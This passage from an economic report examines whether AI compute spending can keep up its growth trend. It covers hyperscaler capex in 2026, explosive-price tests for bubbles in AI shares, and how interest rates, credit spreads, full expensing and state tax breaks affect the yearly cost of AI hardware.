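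Spending in 2026 at first looked likely to fall short of the trend. In February, *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at around $650 billion. By the end of October, the same four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle would need to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the five companies to reach the trend value.

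The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is faster than the 70% trend, but it puts spending only about 8% above the trend, which could be an ordinary quarterly fluctuation. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies spending of $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Spending rose 22% between the second and third quarters, so a flat fourth quarter would be a pause, but it would not be enough to count as a break in the trend.

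The company reports also give reasons to expect both more growth and less. *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of the results, reports that Alphabet's capex more than doubled from a year earlier to $51.4 billion and that the company expects a large increase in 2027. Microsoft's cash capex also more than doubled, to $39.4 billion. Analysts had forecast $4.4 billion more for Alphabet and $6.6 billion more for Microsoft. Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries", a supply problem rather than a funding problem. Oracle expects its capex to fall in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in June 2028.

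Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine companies (the five hyperscalers plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. TrendForce forecasts that their spending will grow another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. It had earlier forecast 50% growth for that year.

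The 106% does not show that spending has accelerated from Epoch AI's 70% trend. It implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, no more than Epoch AI's total for five of them, so the two sources must define capex differently. Even for the hyperscalers alone, totals depend on the definition. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data provider FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments. A forecaster who switches between these series could mistake a change of definition for a break in the trend.

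Rising prices could also make investment grow faster than the amount of hardware it buys. General inflation has had a small effect, reducing 70% growth to about 65% at a rate of just under 3% a year. Computing power itself was getting cheaper through 2025.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year. This raises costs for developers that rent their chips, so higher prices may explain part of the growth in Anthropic's compute spending, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 4× a year. But hardware supply was still growing quickly. Shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters, and their total computing power doubled. Computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6× in a year, faster than the 84% growth in hyperscaler capex, which would be unlikely if most of the extra spending had gone to higher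 prices.

### Did funding change when growth did?

The slowdown in compute growth for the largest models around 2018 is the change of pace with the strongest statistical support, but a shortage of money probably did not cause it. The largest training runs cost so little relative to their developers' budgets that the developers could have kept up the old pace for several more years. The compute record does not show whether they thought this was worth the money.

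Low interest rates alone do not explain the timing of the other two breaks either. Growth in language model compute slowed around June 2020, just after the US Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate to near zero. Chip sales surged in 2023, after the Fed had raised that rate to more than 4%, and their growth slowed in 2024 without a comparable new squeeze on credit. Sales had started from a low base, and buyers could not keep shifting their budgets toward AI chips at the same rate. Interest rates are only one part of financial conditions, so this does not rule out an effect from investors' enthusiasm, which rose sharply after ChatGPT's release.

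One longer record spans several funding cycles. In an addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip. The "AI winters", when AI funding collapsed, had little visible effect. But the older estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten, and growth in that era came mostly from cheaper hardware. Increased spending now accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so a funding collapse would probably have a much larger effect today.

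Capex growth has had no clear break since early 2023, so past data cannot show how a funding reversal would affect it. Funding may now be changing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' combined cash capex was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If that slowed capex growth from 70% to 25% a year starting in October 2026, the slowdown would probably become detectable between late summer 2027 and early 2028.

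## Do tests find a bubble in AI share prices, and would it matter for compute?

Share prices might show earlier than capex that investors' enthusiasm cannot last, so econometricians have tested whether AI shares are in a bubble. They have found explosive price growth in several, including Nvidia and Alphabet, but disagree about the other shares and about what the growth means. The tests also leave out the AI developers that depend most on selling new shares, so they provide only limited evidence about compute.

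### How an explosive-price test works

In theory, a share is worth the present value of its future dividends, which economists call its fundamental value. A bubble is an extra amount that buyers pay only because they expect to sell at a higher price later. They will go on paying it only if they expect it to grow as fast as the return they require, so a bubble keeps compounding until it bursts. An explosive-price test looks for this compounding with the regression

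xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + Σⱼ φⱼΔxₜ₋ⱼ + uₜ,

where xₜ is the price (usually its logarithm) at time t, μ is a constant, the Δx terms are recent price changes, and uₜ is the unpredictable part. If δ = 1, the price is a random walk, and its current level does not help to predict the next change. If δ is greater than 1, the price tends to rise faster the higher it already is. The null hypothesis is δ = 1 and the alternative is δ > 1.

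Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, estimated a δ of 1.033 from monthly data for the 1990s, with a 95% interval of 1.016 to 1.050. As an illustration, they supposed that the Nasdaq was 10% overvalued in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. A bubble growing at the estimated rate would have left the index about 40% overvalued at its March 2000 peak.

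A single regression on a long sample often misses a bubble, because a price that soars and then crashes can look like a random walk. Phillips, Wu and Yu therefore ran the regression on the first 10% of their sample, then reran it after adding each later month. Each run gives a t-statistic, the estimate of δ − 1 divided by its standard error. If the largest t-statistic exceeds a threshold obtained from simulated random walks, the series was probably explosive at some point.

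The same sequence dates the bubble, which starts in the first month when the t-statistic rises above the threshold for a single test and ends in the first month when it falls back below. At the 5% level, this threshold is about −0.08. It is slightly negative because least squares tends to underestimate δ when its true value is 1.

The regression gave no significant evidence of explosive growth when applied once to the Nasdaq from 1973 to 2005. The recursive version rejected a random walk at the 1% level and dated the start of explosive growth to June 1995, 18 months before Greenspan's remark. Dividends did not grow explosively in the same period, so they could not explain the prices unless investors' required return had changed.

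The recursive procedure works poorly when there are several bubbles, because every later regression still includes the earlier boom and crash. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2011), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, solved this by varying the start of the sample as well as its end. For each end date, the analyst tries many start dates and keeps the largest statistic. In US share prices from 1871 to 2010, this extension, known as PSY, identified many historical episodes, while the original procedure found only two.

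### Which AI shares look explosive?

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied PSY to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). They adjusted the individual shares for market and industry movements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran PSY on the same index and shares, then tested an adjusted version.

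*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) uses a different test because the original recursive procedure's thresholds assume constant volatility. AI shares are much more volatile in some months than in others, and a volatile period can look like acceleration. For example, the original procedure flags Nvidia from June to November 2023, which Sarkar and Wells attribute to high volatility.

Their statistic is n(δ − 1), where n is the number of observations so far and δ is the estimate from the regression. They set its thresholds by simulating series with changing volatility. A bubble starts when the statistic exceeds ln(n)/10 for at least two months, and ends when it falls below ln(n)/2 for a month. With 1,000 daily prices, the thresholds are about 0.69 and 3.45. The original procedure used ln(ln n)/100, or about 0.02, for both thresholds. Sarkar and Wells argue that the two should differ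 because a random walk describes the price before a bubble but not after one.

They applied this test to daily prices of twelve companies: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures most advanced AI chips), Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir.

| Study | Nasdaq index | Individual shares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | bubble | six of the Magnificent Seven (not Apple) |
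| Chen and colleagues, PSY without adjustment | none in 2020–2025 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, of the same seven |
| Sarkar and Wells, 2022 to 2026 | none in 2020–2026 | Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir and TSMC, of twelve |

The original recursive procedure flagged eleven of the twelve shares in 2022–2026. It also flagged ten of the eleven that were already listed in 2018–2020, when Sarkar and Wells's test flagged only Tesla. A test that finds a bubble in nearly every share in both periods is not much use for identifying an AI bubble. Sarkar and Wells's test is more selective, but it still detects the 1990s Nasdaq bubble. It dated the start to April 1995, two months earlier than the original procedure did, and the end to September 2000.

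Sarkar and Wells date Alphabet's bubble from October 2025 and TSMC's from September 2025, and both were still under way when their data ended in 2026. For Nvidia, their paper gives January to August 2024 in the introduction but November 2023 to September 2024 in the results. On both sets of dates, the "collapse" came before Nvidia's share price reached the high they cite, about $147 in November 2024. In this test, a collapse means that the price is no longer accelerating enough to meet the threshold, so it can keep rising afterwards.

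Even the flagged share prices are close to a random walk. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ over the whole of 2022–2026, only Micron had a 95% interval entirely above 1. An estimate over the whole period could miss a short bubble, but this result is still a reason to be cautious about the exact dates. Basele and colleagues likewise found that growth after 2022 was barely explosive.

The disagreement over Microsoft, Amazon and Meta remains open. Sarkar and Wells's test allows only one bubble per share, so they compared it with the original procedure and not with PSY. Their criticism therefore does not directly refute Basele and colleagues. A follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), still found exuberance in most of the seven, but concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

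The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that the broader S&P 500 index had also become explosive by late 2025. None of the tests can forecast when a bubble will end. BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) reports that high values of the statistic tend to precede poor returns, but the timing varies widely. The Nasdaq peaked almost five years after its June 1995 start date, so Alphabet's start date gives little information about AI investment in 2027.

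### Explosive prices without a bubble

Fast-growing earnings can also make a share price explosive. Nvidia's price rose about eightfold between January 2023 and November 2024, from $18 to $147. Its yearly sales of computing products rose about ninefold between the fiscal years ending in January 2023 and January 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier. Total revenue grew less because Nvidia already had a large gaming chip business. The price could still be too high if those sales don't last, but a regression on past prices can't show whether they will.

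Phillips, Wu and Yu showed that a changing required return can also make prices explosive for a while without a bubble. If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return r, a share that will pay D next year is worth D/(r − g). With a $1 dividend, 4% growth and an 8% required return, it is worth $25. If the required return falls to 6%, the value doubles to $50. For a forecaster of compute, a price rise caused by a falling required return is as worrying as a bubble, because cheap capital can also end.

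Chen and colleagues measured how often a new technology can cause false alarms in PSY, the standard test for bubbles. They simulated an economy in which a technology raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. Investors price in the extra dividends early, so the price accelerates even though no one is speculating. PSY should have given a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

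They then adjusted the real data for technology. Using data from 2006–2019, they estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology (IT), productivity and patents. They used those three measures to project the index for 2020–2025 and tested the gap between the actual and projected values. The actual index averaged about 17% below the projection, and the test statistic was −0.28, far below the 1.81 needed for even weak evidence of a bubble. For individual companies, they adjusted for revenue and research spending per share. The signals for Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet disappeared, Tesla's remained, and Apple's became significant.

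But this adjustment can also remove part of a real bubble, because high share prices may pay for IT investment, which raises the projection. For example, if a bubble of size b raises the projection by 0.6b, only 0.4b remains in the gap for the test to find. In the projection, 1% more IT investment raises the index by about 2.1%, so if share prices drive spending on data centers, the adjustment is likely to hide some of the bubble. Chen and colleagues accept this, and treat their result as a limit on the unexplained explosive growth, not as proof against speculation.

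*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the evidence without running tests and concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". Wang and Chen consider the large chip and cloud companies better supported by revenue than private model developers, thin-margin software companies and speculative data center projects. Sarkar and Wells found their strongest signs of a bubble in chip companies. The two findings are compatible because a price test does not account for a company's revenue.

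### How share prices could affect compute

Euronews (2025) reported that AI-related shares had accounted for about 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Prices, profits and investment rose together, so this does not show whether high prices caused the investment.

Share prices affect compute spending most directly through the sale of new shares. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion for compute. If investors value it at $400 billion before the sale, it has to give up 4.8% of the company. At $100 billion, it has to give up 16.7%, and its owners might settle for a smaller cluster. Lenders also tend to offer better terms when a borrower's shares are worth more, whether the shares are collateral or just a sign that the company could raise cash. After a fall in share prices, companies that pay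 employees or buy other businesses with shares must use more shares or spend cash that could have bought chips.

These links are strongest for developers that spend more than they earn. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during all of these studies, and a private company's funding rounds provide too few prices for a recursive regression. The hyperscalers have paid for much of their hardware out of earnings and depend less on selling shares.

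Hyperscaler managers still have a reason to follow the market, since they own shares and investors may reward or punish spending. So far, weak share prices have not made them cut back. *Mind on the Market* (2026), a commentary by the asset manager State Street, reports that by July 10, 2026, the Magnificent Seven, which include four of the five hyperscalers, had lagged the S&P 500 by more than 7% that year. Hyperscaler capex was accelerating then. However, lagging the market is much milder than a crash.

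Comparing Alphabet with Microsoft also gives little sign that exuberant share prices drive spending. Alphabet's quarterly capex doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the rise began just before Sarkar and Wells date the start of its bubble. Microsoft's capex doubled too, and they found no sustained bubble in its shares. If Basele and colleagues are right that both companies' shares were already in a bubble, the comparison can't show whether bubbles affect spending.

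In statistical tests, Chen and colleagues found that share returns did not help predict later IT investment, productivity or patents. Their measures cover the whole economy, so the tests could easily miss an effect on a few companies' data centers.

Hyperscaler capex stayed on its earlier trend through 2025, despite the supposed collapse of a bubble in Nvidia's share price in August or September 2024. Spending on AI chips grew more slowly in 2025, but growth in the computing power sold had already slowed before the supposed collapse.

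The episode is weak evidence of what a real crash would do. Nvidia's share price was at a high within three months, so its investors had little reason to withdraw. Nvidia also sells chips instead of buying them, so a fall in its share price would affect its customers mainly through its investments in them and its support for their borrowing. A lasting fall in the valuations of the developers that depend on new equity would be a much better test.

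## How much does AI investment depend on interest rates, subsidies and tax breaks?

Interest rates and taxes affect every company that buys AI chips, even those that don't raise money by selling shares. Economists combine both effects in the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of using an asset, including financing, loss of value and tax effects. A company gains from buying an asset only if the asset earns more than this cost each year. AI investment therefore depends heavily on low interest rates or a tax break if losing either would raise the user cost enough to make many planned data centers not worth building.

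### Why chips are less sensitive to rates than power plants

Hall and Jorgenson (1967) set out the standard approach in *Tax Policy and Investment Behavior*. One version of the formula is

c = P × (r + d) × (1 − τz) / (1 − τ).

Here P is the price of the asset, r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and d is the yearly loss of value as a share of the price. The last fraction adjusts for tax, where τ is the corporate tax rate and z is the present value of the tax deductions for each dollar spent. Deductions reduce the cost of a dollar of equipment to 1 − τz, while tax reduces a dollar of earnings to 1 − τ.

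Leaving tax aside for now, suppose an asset works equally well for N years and is then worthless. To recover its price by the end, the owner has to set aside a fraction d = r / ((1 + r)ᴺ − 1) of the price each year. The table gives the yearly cost of $1,000 of equipment.

| Life of the asset | Cost at 5% | Cost at 7% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $231 | $244 | 6% |
| 30 years | $65 | $81 | 24% |

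At a 5% interest rate, financing makes up about 22% of the yearly cost of a five-year asset and 77% of the yearly cost of a thirty-year one. Computing hardware lasts about five years, while railways and power plants last for decades, so a rise in rates should affect AI hardware much less.

A data center contains both short-lived and long-lived assets. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If two-thirds of the construction cost goes to hardware that lasts five years and the rest to buildings and power equipment that last thirty, raising the interest rate from 5% to 7% increases the total yearly cost by 7%, from about $7.6 billion to $8.1 billion.

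Uncertainty about how quickly chips will lose their value is a bigger problem for a company than higher interest rates. If the hardware lasted four years instead of five, its yearly cost would rise by 22%, about four times the effect of the two-point rise in rates.

The rate rise also rules out only a narrow range of projects. A company that needs a 7% return instead of 5% drops only the hardware purchases it expects to bring in between 23.1 and 24.4 cents a year per dollar spent. AI revenue forecasts are far less precise than that. But if competition pushed expected earnings down toward the user cost, many projects could fall within this range at once.

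### Spending surged while rates rose

The Fed raised its policy rate, the rate on overnight loans between banks, from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, and kept it there until September 2024. Hyperscalers' capital spending still grew about 70% a year from early 2023. The economist Menzie Chinn noted in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (July 2026) that US business investment as a whole also rose throughout 2022 and 2023.

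The user cost, meaning the yearly cost of owning the hardware, explains some of this. If the required return on five-year hardware had risen from 3% to 6%, that cost would have gone up by only about 9%. Construction of US homes, which buyers typically finance over 30 years, shrank in both years.

The episode is still poor evidence that rates have no effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of it, on November 30, 2022. The Fed had already raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4%, so companies learned that AI products could attract a mass audience at a time when capital had become expensive. For example, if better prospects alone would have raised capex by 90% a year and expensive capital reduced that growth by 20 percentage points, capex would have grown 70% a year. It would have grown at the same rate if better prospects had raised it by 70% and rates had no effect.

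Chinn attributes the strength of investment to AI and dates the start of AI capex to ChatGPT's release. AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since business investment was already rising earlier in 2022.

### Companies with cash feel rates less

Chinn attributes the weak response to companies paying out of their own cash flow, which is relatively cheap and less tied to market rates. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), S&P 500 companies had cash equal to 3.3 times their capex in 2021, the year before the tightening. That was three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

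*Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) argues that companies use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell new shares last, because outside investors know less about a project than its managers do and charge extra for the risk of a bad one. If a company can pay for everything it wants to build from its own cash, a higher bond rate has little effect on its plans. If it has to borrow for its last project, a higher rate can stop that project.

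Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen tested whether investment depends more on cash flow when outside money is expensive, using data on 422 US manufacturing companies from 1970 to 1984. They assumed that companies paying low dividends needed all their cash and would find outside money expensive. Among those companies, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment, compared with 23 cents among companies paying high dividends.

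Cash flow may also be a sign of good prospects, which would raise investment even without a financing problem. Kaplan and Zingales (1997) read the financial reports of the 49 low-dividend companies and found that investment followed cash flow most closely at those that seemed least short of money. The 1988 result is therefore better evidence for the order in which companies use funds than for how constrained any one company is.

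A more basic objection to Chinn's account is that cash is not free, because a company could use it to buy Treasury bonds (US government debt) or its own shares. When Treasuries pay 5%, a data center that earns 4% is a worse investment than Treasuries, however the company pays for it. Chinn's explanation works only if managers treat their own cash as cheaper than it is, or if outside money costs noticeably more than cash. Both are plausible, but the 2022–2023 record doesn't show whether either is true.

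However much cash funding protects AI investment from interest rates, that protection is weakening. Hyperscaler capex has caught up with operating cash flow, and BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that borrowing pays for a rising share of capex. Borrowing still covers only part of the total, but Chinn's argument depends on how companies fund the last dollar they spend. If a company has to borrow for its last data center, the bond rate affects the decision to build it, even if cash paid for all the others.

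Chinn expects AI investment to be more sensitive to interest rates from now on, and to be held back by lower share prices, which raise the cost of capital, and by greater uncertainty about future cash flow. The change may be small at first for the strongest hyperscalers, because they can still borrow at rates only slightly above the government's.

### Borrowing costs at the end of 2026

The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point in September 2026, by a vote of 12–0 (Federal Reserve, 2026). CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributes the rise to inflation from soaring energy prices. The rate is now 3.75% to 4%, the same range as when ChatGPT came out. In October the committee voted 10–2 to keep it there, but almost all officials expected to raise it further, according to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the meeting's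 minutes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, reported that traders saw a 96% chance of another quarter-point rise at the December 8–9 meeting. If financing rates rose by the same amount, the yearly cost of five-year hardware would increase by about 0.7%.

Long-term rates matter more, since companies rarely finance data centers with overnight loans. The ten-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007 in mid-September (Ruberry, *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007*, 2026). In early December it was 5.06% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026), roughly a point higher than a year before. A rise in rates from 5% to 6% adds about 3% to the yearly cost of a five-year asset and 12% to that of a thirty-year one.

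Companies also pay a credit spread, the extra yield investors require over government bonds of the same maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A Reuters analysis (Murugaboopathy, 2026) compared the median spreads on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

| Maturity | 2025 | 2026, to early July |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 |
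| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |

These increases add very little to the yearly cost of hardware. Ten basis points raise it by about 0.3% for hardware that lasts five years. Weaker demand for the bonds is clearer in investors' orders than in bond prices. Investors ordered nearly five times the amount on sale in February, but less than twice the amount on sale in July.

Later reports describe a larger rise in spreads. 凤凰网's *科技巨头们发债如喝水，债市说喝不动了* (2026) reports that technology companies' spreads had reached 89 basis points by August, 9 more than the market as a whole for investment-grade bonds, which have a low risk of default. A year earlier, the technology giants' spreads were among the lowest in the market. Amazon paid a spread of about 120 basis points on a large long-term bond, roughly double what analysts thought it would have paid a year before. But even a 60-basis-point increase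 raises the yearly cost of hardware with a five-year life by less than 2%.

Weaker borrowers pay much higher interest rates. In October, the spread on a SpaceX bond due in 2046 reached 279 basis points, according to 杨 in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*. SpaceX was also seeking to borrow $40 billion for Nvidia chips, and the lower-rated part was likely to cost about 8.3%. Paying 8.3% instead of 5.5% raises the yearly cost of five-year hardware by about 8%.

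Companies in general still pay a low premium over the US government to borrow. The average spread on US investment-grade bonds was 87 basis points, below the ten-year average of about 109. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that buyers were competing for bonds from other industries while demanding concessions from AI companies. Portfolio managers said they were worried about the volume and unpredictability of AI borrowing, not about default. The spread on AI companies' bonds is therefore a better indicator for forecasting AI investment than credit spreads in general.

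### Can the Fed slow the AI boom?

Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that AI-related demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach", Lichtenberg reported. Fed chair Kevin Warsh disagrees. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that interest rates "get in the cracks", and reports that he saw widening spreads as a sign that investors were becoming more selective.

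The user cost suggests that Donovan is closer to the truth about chips bought by the strongest companies, and Warsh about everyone else. A hyperscaler that expects to earn 20% on a cluster won't cancel it if its borrowing costs rise by a percentage point. A data center developer with a single tenant and an 8% loan might cancel, and so might a utility planning a thirty-year power plant.

Past investment cycles also suggest that interest rates take time to affect investment. S&P Global divides these cycles into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Historically, investment kept rising while monetary policy tightened, and began to fall when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. If that pattern holds, falling returns could end the AI boom without a further rise in rates. Rising rates could hasten the end but would seldom cause it alone.

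Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to run into trouble if interest rates stay at their current level or higher for more than a quarter or two, according to 冀 (2026), *当科技巨头成为“影子银行*. He argues that enthusiasm and optimism now support AI investment, and a user cost calculation leaves these out. Higher rates could reduce that enthusiasm by much more than they raise the cost of a chip.

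AI investment also pushes interest rates up, which makes it harder to measure how much the investment depends on them. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure among the reasons market commentators gave for higher Treasury yields. AMRO, a research body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, estimated that hyperscaler bond announcements had raised the ten-year yield by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America. Many Fed officials also thought that demand from the AI build-out was raising consumer prices, which gives them a reason to raise rates.

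A strong AI boom can therefore produce high rates and high investment together, so a simple correlation between the two would make high rates look harmless. If AI companies borrowed and built less, rates would probably fall a little, which would soften the downturn by making the remaining projects cheaper to finance.

### What full expensing is worth

The US government also lowers the user cost through tax law. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025, lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. This rule, known as full expensing or 100% bonus depreciation, covers servers, networking and most power equipment, but not ordinary data center buildings. It has no expiry date. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation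 estimated that it would reduce federal revenue by $363 billion from 2025 to 2034.

Without full expensing, computers fall under a five-year schedule that spreads deductions over six tax years, because it assumes that equipment arrives in the middle of the first:

| Tax year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of price deducted | 20% | 32% | 19.2% | 11.52% | 11.52% | 5.76% |

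If a company discounts future money at 8% a year and takes the first deduction immediately, these deductions are worth 87.6 cents today per dollar of equipment. Full expensing raises that to a dollar. At a 21% tax rate, the extra 12.4 cents of deductions saves the company about 2.6% of the equipment's price.

In the user cost formula, full expensing sets z to 1, so the tax fraction becomes (1 − τ) / (1 − τ) = 1 and the corporate tax no longer discourages the investment. Under the five-year depreciation schedule, the fraction is about 1.033. Repealing full expensing would therefore raise the yearly cost of hardware by 3.3%, about as much as raising the financing rate from 5% to 6.2%.

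The effect on cash is much larger. For every $100 billion of equipment, full expensing allows $100 billion of deductions in the first year instead of $20 billion. At a 21% tax rate, the extra $80 billion reduces that year's tax by $16.8 billion. Most of this saving works like a loan from the government, because the company has no deductions left for that equipment in later years and so pays more tax then.

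The loan provides more cash the faster a company's eligible spending grows. If that spending is constant, the company gains nothing after the first few years, because the deductions it brings forward only replace ones it has already claimed. If spending grows 70% a year, the company's tax bill is lower every year by about 10.6% of that year's spending. Full expensing therefore gives companies the most cash during the boom, and the benefit shrinks if spending slows for some other reason.

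The AI boom clearly began without full expensing. An earlier law had allowed full expensing until the end of 2022, then cut the first-year deduction to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. These cuts took away a benefit worth about 1.6% of the price of new equipment, and hyperscaler capex stayed on trend. As with interest rates, this is only a rough test of how much the boom needed the tax break, because AI prospects were improving at the same time.

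Companies in general respond to this kind of tax break. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) compared industries whose equipment gained a lot from earlier rounds of bonus depreciation with industries whose equipment gained little. It estimated that the tax break raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Small companies responded 95% more than large ones, and companies responded strongly only when the tax saving was immediate. Hyperscalers are among the largest companies, so the average response probably overstates theirs, at least while they had plenty of cash.

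### Research costs and interest

The 2025 law also restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, including software developers' wages. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to deduct these costs over five years. Under the same assumptions as before, an immediate deduction is worth about 3.6% of the cost and brings forward $18.9 billion of cash per $100 billion spent. The restored deduction has no expiry date either, and the Joint Committee estimated its ten-year cost at about $141 billion. Companies must still deduct the cost of research they conduct abroad over 15 years.

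One part of the tax relief is temporary. Companies could deduct any 2022–2024 domestic research costs they had not yet deducted, either all in 2025 or half in 2025 and half in 2026. This tax saving arrived just as capital spending was catching up with cash flow, and it will not recur in 2027.

A third change can let companies that borrow deduct more interest. US law limits a company's interest deductions to about 30% of its earnings. From 2022 to 2024, the limit applied to earnings after depreciation, so a company that expensed a large cluster could have lost most of its interest deductions. The 2025 law applies the limit to earnings before depreciation, with no expiry date.

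AI developers that lose money benefit less directly from these rules, because they have little taxable income to deduct from. They can carry their losses forward to later years, or rent computing power from a profitable hyperscaler that can use the deductions. In that case, competition between cloud companies would determine how much of the tax saving reaches the developers.

These rules have no expiry date, but they may not last. Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002, let it lapse for 2005 to 2007, and has since set it at several levels between 40% and 100%. Full expensing has ended before, and a future Congress looking for revenue could end it again within the period the 2030 forecasts cover.

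### Chip factories and sales taxes

Chip factories get the largest US subsidy in proportion to cost. The 2025 law raised an existing tax credit from 25% to 35% of the cost of a factory and its equipment, for property that enters service after 2025. The credit applies only if construction begins by December 31, 2026, but factories under construction by then keep it, so its expiry would affect chip supply only after several years.

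A 35% tax credit makes a large difference to whether a company builds a factory in the United States, but much less to the price of an AI chip. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where the credit does not apply, and manufacturing is a modest part of what buyers pay because Nvidia's margin is high.

State sales tax exemptions may matter more to data centers than full expensing. More than 30 states exempt data center equipment. Without an exemption, a 6% sales tax would raise the user cost of servers by 6%, more than repealing full expensing would and about as much as a two-point rise in interest rates. A company would pay the tax again each time it replaced its hardware.

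Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gave up $928 million in revenue through its tax exemption for data centers in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a 2024 report by the state legislature's audit commission. Under the law at that time, the exemption lasted until 2035, and companies that invested enough could extend it to 2040 or 2050. The commission had earlier estimated that 90% of the investment by companies that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

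That estimate is weak evidence about AI investment as a whole, because most of those data centers would have gone to another state. If most states repealed their tax breaks, however, costs would rise everywhere. Public opinion is moving in that direction. Measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places in the November 2026 elections, according to Lichtenberg, and the governors-elect of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. Those measures mostly limit where companies can build, but governments that want fewer data centers have little reason to keep subsidizing them.

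### Support in China and Europe

Chinese support relies more on state investment than on tax deductions. In May 2024, the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund, the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and a planned life of 15 years. In early 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan AI fund. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips.

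The European Union's InvestAI program, announced in February 2025, aims to mobilize €200 billion of public and private money, including €20 billion for very large AI computing centers called "gigafactories". The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aims for €43 billion of public and private investment in chips by 2030. Both totals include private money that companies might have spent anyway.

Chinese and European government programs matter a great deal to capacity in those regions but little to the global trend. China's entire third Big Fund equals about 6% of what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Since American companies train most of the largest models, frontier compute would grow at almost the same pace if China and Europe withdrew their support.

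### If the support ended

The table gives the effect of each change on the yearly cost of five-year hardware.

| Change | Increase in yearly cost | When current support ends |
|---|---|---|
| Financing rate rises from 5% to 7% | 5.6% | no fixed date |
| Congress repeals full expensing | 3.3% | no expiry date |
| All states charge a 6% sales tax on servers | 6% | varies by state |

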